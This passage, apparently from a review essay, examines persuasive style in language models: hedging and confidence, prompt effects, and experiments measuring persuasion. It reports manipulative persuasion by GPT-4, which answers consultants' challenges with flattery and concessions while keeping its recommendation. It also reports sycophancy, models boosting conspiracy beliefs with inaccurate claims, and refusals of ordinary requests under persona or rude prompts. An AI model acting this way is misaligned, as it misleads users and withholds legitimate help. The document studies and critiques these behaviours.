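A model might use "probably" differently from people but consistently enough for readers to learn how much confidence the word indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 question sets. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge on some questions, then used it to predict the model's confidence when the hedge appeared elsewhere. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on other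 sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12. A hedge's meaning therefore shifted with the subject, though much less for some models than for others. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that the share of correct answers that goes with a given hedge also changes considerably between datasets.

Readers don't assign a fixed level of confidence to each hedge either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range of confidence for each hedged answer. The ranges were typically 22 to 29 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain expressions than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. Calibration errors calculated from a single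 number per hedge are therefore less precise than they appear.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't solve the problem. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that stated percentages matched accuracy less closely than worded confidence did. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options matched it most closely. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer commercial models on one narrow task, judging a writer's age. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers.

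*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether the internal signals could be used to decide which answers to hedge. It ranked answers by internal confidence and reworded the least confident ones to sound unsure, so that errors would be easier to spot, but rewording every answer worked at least as well. Terranova and colleagues' results suggest that option probabilities may be more useful for multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers, they found that word probabilities matched accuracy less well than the hedges did, perhaps because those probabilities partly measure how fluent a sentence is.

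## How prompts bring out, change or suppress persuasive style

Tao and colleagues made models sound less certain by asking them to hedge when unsure. Other instructions can change a text's rhetorical devices, persuasion techniques and framing, so a researcher who finds persuasion in a model's replies has to consider how much of it came from the prompt.

*Spontaneous persuasion* is a model's use of persuasion techniques when nobody has asked it to persuade. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why they are tired at work, and the reply adds that most people who try a standing desk never go back. That appeal to popularity is spontaneous. If a furniture shop had asked for an advertisement, the same sentence would be persuasion on request, so an analyst has to see the prompt to tell the two apart.

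Most experiments on persuasive models ask the model to persuade. They use *elicitation prompts*, which are instructions that researchers write to make a model produce the kind of text they want to measure. These prompts produce plenty of persuasive text, but they reveal little about a model's *propensity* to persuade, meaning how often it does so in everyday use.

### An audit of everyday questions

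Poungpeth and colleagues measured that propensity in an April 2026 audit. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums covering marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects. They condensed each post into a one-sentence question, such as why gluten intolerance is more common now even though people have eaten bread for thousands of years.

A language model played the user. Its prompt gave it one of 15 response styles, such as arguing, venting, asking for facts or sharing an anecdote, and told it to leave once it had the information. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) answered under two prompts, a minimal one and one that told them to be persuasive. There was one conversation for each combination of 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two prompts, or 6,000 in total.

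Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled up to three techniques in each reply, using the 40-technique scheme. The researchers chose Gemini over GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 after comparing all three models' labels with those of two experts on 53 replies. To compare the replies with human writing, they also labelled 372 of the most upvoted comments under the original posts.

| Share of texts that contain | Models, minimal prompt | Models, told to persuade | Reddit comments |
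|---|---|---|---|
| Any technique | 99.96% | – | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | – | 10.5% |

Under the minimal prompt, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. In this scheme, "framing" means only stressing gains or losses. "Reflective thinking" means prompting readers to reason about their own case, for instance by asking a smoker what has made them think about quitting now. The Reddit users used negative emotion more often (by 10.3 percentage points), as well as personal testimony from non-experts (by 7.8). Some of the percentages here come from adding or subtracting published differences.

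Persuasive style varied widely by topic. Logical appeals appeared in 76% to 82% of replies about marketing, politics and general explanations. If the four topics supplied equal numbers of replies, the rate for mental health would be only about 40%. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the mental health replies, and affirmation, compliments and appeals to positive emotion were also more common there. Most people in distress would want to be spoken to this way, but Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much affirmation could also endorse harmful beliefs or discourage someone from seeking professional help.

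The models had somewhat different profiles:

| Model | Techniques it used more than the models did overall (percentage points) | Distance from Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Positive emotion (+11.1), affirmation (+7.3) | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logical appeal (+9.2), evidence (+8.0) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | Framing (+8.3) | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reciprocity (+7.5), reflective thinking (+6.9) | 0.22 |

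The distance in the last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts use every technique in the same proportions and rises as the proportions grow further apart.

### What the instruction to persuade changed

When the prompt told the models to persuade, they used more logical appeals and much more framing, and reflective thinking almost disappeared. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that the text in earlier experiments, which asked for maximum persuasion, bears little resemblance to spontaneous persuasion. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because logical appeal and framing were the two most common techniques under both prompts. The clearest change is the loss of reflective thinking, such as asking a smoker what has made quitting hard before. Such a question gives the smoker some say in where the conversation goes, and an experiment that uses only a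 prompt that tells the model to persuade would almost never record it.

The word "persuasive" may not have caused these changes by itself. The longer prompt also cast the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, told it to consider language, tone and structure, and gave it the goal of convincing the user that its answer was correct. That goal could itself make the model less likely to ask open questions. Adding a single sentence about persuasion to the minimal prompt would have been a cleaner test.

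The limit of three labels per reply may also exaggerate the drop. If a persuasive reply contains a logical appeal, framing, evidence and a reflective question, one of the four must go unlabelled. Some replies may therefore contain reflective thinking that went unlabelled because other techniques were more prominent.

### How much the audit establishes

#### Length

The audit's most striking result is the gap between 99.96% and 63.4%, but Poungpeth and colleagues report no control for length. If 63.4% were the rate for any text as long as a typical Reddit comment, about 99.97% of replies eight times as long would contain a technique (1 − 0.366⁸). Chatbots often write several hundred words, while popular comments have a few dozen, so length alone could explain the whole gap.

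Length doesn't as easily explain why people and models used different techniques. Longer replies have more room for appeals to negative emotion, yet the comments contained more of them. This comparison is still imperfect because the three-label limit affects long replies most. Counting every technique and dividing by the number of words would have avoided both problems.

#### Labels

The two experts' agreement on the 53 replies was 0.847 by micro-averaged kappa and 0.597 by macro-averaged kappa. The lower macro average means that the experts agreed less on rare techniques. With 40 techniques and only 53 replies, many techniques may have appeared just once or twice, or not at all. The audit's rates for logical appeal and framing are therefore better supported than its rates for rare techniques.

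Gemini's labels were correct 58.3% of the time, even though the researchers accepted a label if either expert had used it. On a looser measure, which apparently requires only one correct label per reply, it scored 98.1% on the models' replies and 73.3% on Reddit comments. It is therefore fairly safe to say that nearly every reply contains some technique on the list, but the ranking of techniques is less certain. If Gemini missed more techniques in comments than in replies, the true rate for human comments is higher than 63.4%.

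Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models under audit. Some model judges rate the quality of texts from their own family more highly, but it is unclear whether a similar bias would raise or lower a count of techniques. Having a second model label a sample of the replies would have been an easy check.

The labelling prompt also uses a loose standard for logical appeals, with one example counting an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. By that standard, nearly any explanation qualifies, so it makes sense that the forum devoted to explanations had the highest rate of such appeals, at 82%.

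#### Simulated conversations

The models' persuasive techniques hardly varied with the user's response style. Compliments were 16.4 points more common when the user shared an anecdote, and evidence was 11.8 points more common when the user asked factual questions, but logical appeal remained the most common technique throughout. Poungpeth and colleagues infer that a user's manner has little influence on how models persuade.

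The design makes any effect of the user's style on the replies hard to detect. Every conversation began with the same neutral question, so a model's first reply could not reflect that style. Half of the conversations used the minimal prompt, and there were 7,657 replies in 3,000 conversations, so first replies made up roughly 39% of the total. Leaving out first replies would give a fairer test. Real users, unlike simulated ones, also have something at stake, especially in conversations about depression.

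Even the minimal prompt differed slightly from an ordinary conversation. It supplied the history and asked for "the next response AI would make", so a model might respond by imitating how an AI typically talks. A chatbot in ordinary use receives the message directly, often after a long system prompt. Poungpeth and colleagues generated each turn separately because this gave more realistic replies than generating both sides at once. They list bullet points, politeness and length among the signs of realism, so their method may have favoured long replies from the start.

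The audit still supports the claim that all five models routinely gave reasons and presented things in an attractive light when answering questions that did not call for persuasion. It doesn't establish that they did so more densely than people do, or that their answers changed anyone's mind.

### Challenges that met more persuasion

A user can also bring out persuasion by disagreeing. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues. The researchers followed 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

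Many of the consultants tried to check the model's suggestions by asking for justification or pointing out inconsistencies. GPT-4 tended to respond in three stages:

1. It supplied more statistics and analysis in support of its first conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion.
3. If the challenges continued, it combined claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch.

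Some replies conceded a point without changing the recommendation. GPT-4 told one consultant, "You are correct in your assessment", and in other replies it apologized for errors while treating them as minor. An analyst who counted apologies and agreement would conclude that the model was changing its position, so a study of this behaviour has to record the wording and the recommendation separately.

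Reports of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate the model's output, so they may be a subset of a larger group. If so, the study is evidence of what happens after users challenge the model, but not of how often users in general encounter this behaviour.

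A request for justification also invites more argument. If a consultant asks why the model chose a brand and receives four reasons, the model has done what the consultant asked. The more telling evidence is that GPT-4 went further than that: MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions large volumes of data and analysis that users had not requested. Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, points out that it used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. This second objection is important because defending an answer is only a fault when the answer is wrong:

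| Situation | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, sound objection | Stubbornness | Proper correction |
| Right answer, mistaken objection | Proper defence | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |

A good test of how models respond to disagreement needs questions with known answers and objections that push both towards and away from those answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) uses this design over several rounds and reports a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes seven models that gave way to users who were wrong. The consultants' experience with GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how current models respond to disagreement, though a model could easily be stubborn on open-ended business questions and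 sycophantic on factual ones.

Lifshitz attributes the behaviour to a design that aims at "adoption and stickiness". Conversation logs can't confirm that explanation, because they record only what the model wrote, not why its training led it to write that way. Walsh advises checking answers outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic replies. Asking for such replies might remove the flattery, but an academic tone would probably encourage logical appeals, the most common technique the audit found.

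### Emotional and rational prompts

Asking a model for a particular kind of persuasion can have unexpected results. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. It compared three prompts for arguments to change someone's mind on topics such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. One prompt specified emotional arguments, another specified rational arguments, and the third didn't specify a kind.

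The researchers scored the replies with LIWC, a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as sadness or causation. They treated words about thinking as signs of rational persuasion and words about feeling as signs of emotional persuasion. The emotional prompt produced the most emotional language. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emotional arguments, 11% of the words fell into the broad category of affect.

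Less predictably, the emotional prompt also produced more words about thinking than the rational prompt did on almost every measure, including tentative words and words that express certainty. The main exception was words about causation, which most models used more often with one of the other two prompts. Anger was more common under the rational prompt than the emotional one, and for most models it was highest when the prompt specified neither.

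Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that emotional prompts make arguments more cognitively complex, but a word count can't establish that. For example, "I know you think this could never happen to you" contains "know" and "think" but no argument. An emotional appeal often addresses readers directly and describes what they might be thinking, which would raise the count without making the reasoning more complex. Words in some categories are also very rare. The highest score for anxiety was 0.46%, or about one word in 217.

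The emotional and rational prompts also gave the reader's gender and the level of a personality trait, while the baseline prompt gave neither. Any gap between the baseline and the other two could therefore come from the description of the reader. The comparison between the emotional and rational prompts is cleaner because they share a template. The baseline also asked for arguments "to change someone's mind", so it measures how a model persuades by default when asked to, not its spontaneous persuasion.

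Four of the researchers also read 517 of the emotional and rational replies and checked each for six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A principle counted as present if at least three of the four identified it.

| Principle | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Social proof | 59.0% |
| Authority | 45.6% |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% |
| Liking | 27.1% |
| Scarcity | 8.3% |
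| Reciprocity | 1.9% |

Social proof ranks first here but was not among the six most common techniques in the audit. The models, topics and labels also differed, so the instruction to persuade is only one possible reason for the change. Appeals to logic could not have ranked first here because Cialdini's list has no category for them.

### Ordinary prompt design

People change a model's persuasive style when they give it a role, describe the audience, or ask for a friendlier tone or a shorter answer, even though most people who write prompts are not trying to study persuasion.

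#### Roles and audiences

*Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to see how changing a prompt changes a model's replies. The researchers collect many replies to each version of a prompt, then use software to detect topics, grammatical styles and formatting. They display the results in a grid, with a column for each reply and a row for each feature, so that consistent changes stand out from random variation.

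In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 how much more light a telescope gathers than the human eye. They sampled 50 replies with no role, 50 in the role of a physically disabled person and 50 in the role of an African person. With no role, the model set out the calculation. With a role, it wrote more conversationally and often brought in stereotypes, such as remarking that an African person might lack access to telescopes. In the African role, it sometimes refused to answer. The roles changed the content as well as the style, although the right answer is the same for everyone.

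A role can also change the language of a message without changing how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write political messages in the language of a US party's supporters. In an experiment with 4,955 people, these messages were not significantly more or less persuasive overall than messages GPT-4 wrote without a role.

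Describing the audience may have a larger effect. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total, in which ChatGPT wrote messages for people with particular personalities, political views or moral values. A single short prompt that named or described the relevant trait was enough to make the messages more influential. A model will also adapt to an audience in ways the user may not want. In the texts that Pauli and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 used different vocabularies for women and men.

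#### Tone

The tone of a prompt can affect the reply, as can the tone it asks for. Alnouri and colleagues put a question about the philosopher G. E. Moore's ethics to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, in polite, neutral and rude versions, and collected 100 replies to each. The model consistently refused the rude version, sometimes steering the user towards a more respectful discussion. It also refused some of the neutral requests, but it always answered the polite ones, and in more detail. The researchers found no significant difference in grammatical style. A larger model might not react this way, but if one version of a prompt leads to more refusals, the average number of persuasion techniques per reply will change even if the answers themselves do not.

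#### Length

Asking a model to be more or less persuasive often changes the length of its text as well as its style. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites experiments in which such instructions noticeably altered both length and persuasiveness. A researcher who compares the two versions can't tell whether extra persuasive techniques in one version come from a more persuasive style or from more sentences.

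Length may also affect readers. In one experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), coached human experts could match an AI system only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The researchers applied both limits at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that an instruction to keep replies short could make a model less persuasive.

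#### Style rules

Broad requests for a different style can have little effect. Alnouri and colleagues compared stories about making an artificial human and falling in love with it, 100 written by people and 100 each by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The human stories followed what characters did and how they reacted, while GPT-4o's were denser and had more nouns. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write in an average human style and hide its advanced writing skills, its stories became only slightly more like the human ones.

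Narrow rules seem to work better. In Boggia's tests, a one-line instruction to avoid the "not X but Y" figure eliminated it from the Italian texts of the two larger Claude models. The two experiments used different models and measures, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a rule against a named construction specifies what to leave out, while a model asked for "average human style" has to work out which of hundreds of features to change and by how much.

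An instruction about content can also limit persuasion without mentioning style. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for conspiracy theories in conversations with people who were unsure about them. The models raised belief in the theories, but adding an instruction to provide only accurate information made them far less effective. That instruction still allows a model to use metaphors and sound confident, but not to invent the evidence that a case for a false theory often needs.

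Developers write style rules into system prompts, and some publish those prompts. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, told the models not to begin a reply by praising the user's question and not to use lists in casual conversation. Such a rule is good evidence that the developer wanted to prevent a habit, but it is not evidence that the rule worked. To test that, a researcher could send the same requests with the full prompt, with only that rule removed, and without the prompt.

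The few measurements suggest that developers' prompts can have substantial effects. Milička and colleagues found that OpenAI's long system prompt for ChatGPT moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's style towards that of newer models. Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness made Claude's rhetoric more symmetrical but its replies less helpful. Anthropic applies its published prompts in its own apps but not to requests through its API, which researchers generally use. An audit through the API therefore tests a model without the style rules that most of its users' conversations include.

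### Separating a model's habit from a prompt's effect

Researchers can't tell from a single prompt whether a model uses a persuasive technique habitually or in response to the prompt's wording. They need a condition with minimal instructions, several wordings of every condition, and many replies to each wording.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model uses social proof when it gives advice, and how much an instruction to persuade adds. The researcher writes three plain requests for the same advice, then makes a second version of each by adding a differently worded instruction to persuade. These invented figures show the share of 100 replies to each version that contain social proof:

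| Wording | Plain request | With an instruction to persuade | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 52% | 22 |
| B | 34% | 35% | 1 |
| C | 26% | 63% | 37 |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 20 |

With 100 replies and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100). The rates for the plain requests differ by no more than chance could easily produce, so a rate of about 30% looks stable. To call it excessive, the researcher would still need to know how often people use social proof when giving the same advice.

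The effect of the instructions to persuade varies with their wording. They raise the rate by 20 points on average, but a study that used only wording B would have found no effect, and one that used only wording C would have found nearly twice the average. Collecting more replies to one wording would only make the estimate for that wording more precise. The number of wordings limits how far the result applies to instructions to persuade in general, and three is very few.

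The audit of everyday questions covered 40 topics and thousands of replies, but it apparently used only one wording for each of its two conditions, so its 77.4% rate of logical appeals applies to that particular instruction. Amayuelas and colleagues found that replacing one neutral word in a request could shift a model's political position, so using a different word for "persuade" could plausibly change the rate too.

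A minimal condition with no system prompt shows fairly well what training alone has produced, and it suits comparisons between models. But few people use a chatbot that way, so for a claim about what users of a particular app read, the right baseline is the app with its system prompt in place. Testing both would show whether a stylistic habit comes from the model or from the developer's instructions, which the developer can change quickly.

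Researchers should also record length and refusals for every version. Asking for 150 words in each condition makes the replies easier to compare, but a length limit is also a style instruction. A model that would otherwise write 400 words may drop its caveats and keep its strongest reason, which would make the reply look more one-sided than what it writes without a limit. It is safer to run the comparison both with and without the limit, and to report techniques per 100 words as well as per reply.

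## Whether persuasive style changes readers' minds

Writers on persuasive style often infer that a text is persuasive because it contains a technique that persuades people. For example, they might reason that the standing-desk reply should win over the tired office worker because it appeals to popularity, and such appeals persuade people.

Both premises are uncertain. Annotators often disagree about whether a text contains a technique, and a technique that worked in one experiment may not work with other readers, topics or wording. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion can be false, because a technique takes up space. A reply that uses three sentences to describe what other workers do has three fewer for evidence, and might persuade less than a plain reply.

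*How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of three and parallel phrases make ChatGPT's essays on care robots and the four-day week more persuasive, but the study did not compare essays with and without these figures. It did survey 62 students before and after they read the essays, which few studies of rhetoric do.

In the study by Raffini and colleagues, every essay argued in favour of its topic. Among students who read about robots, the average rating of technology for supporting elderly people rose from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, while agreement that robots could help elderly people at home fell from 3.8 to 3.6. The study had no control group, so the essays may not have caused either change. Raffini and colleagues suggest that the stronger rhetoric in the robot essays may have made them less persuasive than the essays on the four-day week. But robots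 also raise more ethical objections than a four-day week, so the topic could explain the difference just as well.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Testing the argument takes an experiment like that of Akbulut and colleagues, which has a control group and collects ratings before and after a conversation. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that the groups are similar on average, including in how easily people change their minds. The control group usually talks about something else, so researchers can account for changes that would have happened anyway. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who rated a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher. Some of those ratings were probably high by chance and would have fallen when people were asked again, so a control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

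Some experiments add a tougher comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that the models were more persuasive.

Researchers report the effect in percentage points on the rating scale. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating was 10 points further in the intended direction than in the control group. The same average could come from many small shifts or a few large ones, so a 10-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

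### Facts, stories and moral appeals

The political experiments that the AI Security Institute summarised tested whole strategies of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, randomly chose one of eight prompts for each persuasive conversation:

| Prompt | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence |
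| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing |
| Debate | Use rhetorical elements from parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Choose freely from the strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, which was 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average.

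Hackenburg and colleagues also measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made per conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76, though the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

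Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the results show that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. They are weaker evidence that the claims themselves caused the increase, since a prompt can also change a reply's length, tone and order. In the same experiments, the team also trained a program to predict which of several possible replies would persuade most, then had open models send the reply it chose. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of that gain, so most of it probably came from better claims, better wording or something else.

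#### The cost in accuracy

The information prompt also made models less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's rate fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

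False claims may be a by-product of asking a model for so many facts, and may not themselves make it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about a model that fabricates much more often.

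### Debaters and an AI slowed to their pace

If facts are so effective, people who are good at using them should compete well with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants. It is the latest version of the study in which coached experts could match an AI only when it was slowed down. In the first three experiments, people and AI systems argued for positions on ten British policy issues, and the AI systems used the information strategy. The control was a non-political chat.

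| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After this practice, they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their gain of 1 point in persuasion could easily have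 been due to chance.

These results go further than earlier comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people in the research available in 2025, and the results varied widely between studies.

The second experiment also included an AI held to the debaters' message length and speed:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
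|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effects (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to spot false claims, because the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

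### Whether the number of claims is the cause

The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual readers, so the number of claims would predict the result of a single conversation far less well. Groups such as random online workers and a new Claude model also differ in knowledge, fluency and effort, and any of these could affect both how many claims they make and how persuasive they are. The difference between 0.89 and 0.75 rests on the same 13 averages. A separate analysis gives better evidence that accuracy matters little, because it found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

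The restricted AI provides experimental evidence, but the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. A reader who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest or think of an objection. The restricted AI also made more claims per 100 words, about 3.4 compared with 1.9 for the unrestricted AI, based on total words estimated by multiplying words per message by the average number of turns. If claims explain the difference in persuasion, their total number matters rather than their density.

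The total number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness either. A 54% increase of about 1.6 claims implies that the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so the debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or something other than claims made up the difference.

Two findings favour claims over length. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both in one analysis, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

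#### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello and colleagues had 1,290 believers in conspiracy theories talk to a model that argued against those theories, and changed one part of the standard treatment at a time. One group talked to a model instructed to inform without trying to persuade. Another received replies about half the usual length, and a third was told that the conversation was a debate. None of these changes substantially weakened the treatment's effect on belief. The effect fell substantially only when the model had to persuade without facts, counterarguments or reasoning.

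This is good evidence that the arguments mattered more than the style of the conversation. Style could still have played a smaller role. The researchers planned for groups just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a change in tone that reduced it by a fifth. The result for length also doesn't contradict the experiment with debaters, where the restricted AI's messages were less than a fifth as long as usual. A more direct test would assign length, speed and number of claims separately, for instance by padding some short replies with polite remarks that contain no facts.

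It is also unclear why more claims would persuade readers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument a particular reader finds convincing, or that readers treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a list of facts would persuade in the same way as the "20 reasons" in Petty and Cacioppo's cigarette advertisement.

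#### Attitudes and actions

Facts may be less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether participants signed real British petitions after talking to a model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that information-dense conversations in that study were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes.

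For their own experiment on donations to Save the Children, they therefore told the AI to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The experiment did not compare this strategy with a story or a moral appeal, so it doesn't show how much of the AI's success came from using facts.

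### Confident wording and complex prose

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that confident wording may contribute to persuasion. Participants took a quiz with two possible answers to each question while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of them. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn money by succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

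The researchers looked for the cause in several features of the messages, including three kinds of stance marker, also known as *conviction markers*:

| Marker | Examples | Claude compared with people | Did it predict agreement with the persuader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | "completely", "totally" | More | Yes |
| Boosters | "deeply", "heartily" | Fewer | No |
| Hedges | "maybe", "probably" | Fewer | No |

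The mediation analysis multiplied an estimate of how much using Claude changed a feature by an estimate of how much agreement rose with that feature. In this analysis, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point advantage.

Only the first estimate comes from random assignment, because the researchers decided who talked to Claude but not how often a persuader wrote "completely." Human persuaders who used such words may have known the answer and explained it better. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may stand in for features the study didn't measure. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude did, yet its overall advantage over people was not statistically significant.

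The experiment with debaters also counts against conviction markers as a general explanation. The AI in that study used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its advantage. The difference in tasks may explain the different results, because a partner's certainty in a quiz is a useful clue to who knows the answer, while a stranger's certainty about tax policy is not.

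Confidence can also become a disadvantage. Claude's lead over people shrank by about a point with each question. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their agreement with Claude on later questions fell from 73% to 61%, a drop that human persuaders did not see. Liu and colleagues also suggest that repetitive phrasing may have put quiz takers off, since another Claude model counted more repeated rhetorical patterns in the two models' chats than in people's.

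Raffini and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Carrasco-Farré found arguments by models and people about equally persuasive, although the models' arguments used more complex grammar and vocabulary and more moral language. Carrasco-Farré suggested that complex text might be more persuasive because it takes more mental effort to read, contrary to the usual advice to write simply. Equal persuasiveness gives little support to that idea, because complexity could have helped, hurt or made no difference, with other features offsetting any effect. The moral reframing prompt did poorly in the 2025 experiments, which is also a reason to doubt that moral language gives models an advantage, though that prompt changed the arguments as well as the vocabulary.

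### The same claims in different wording

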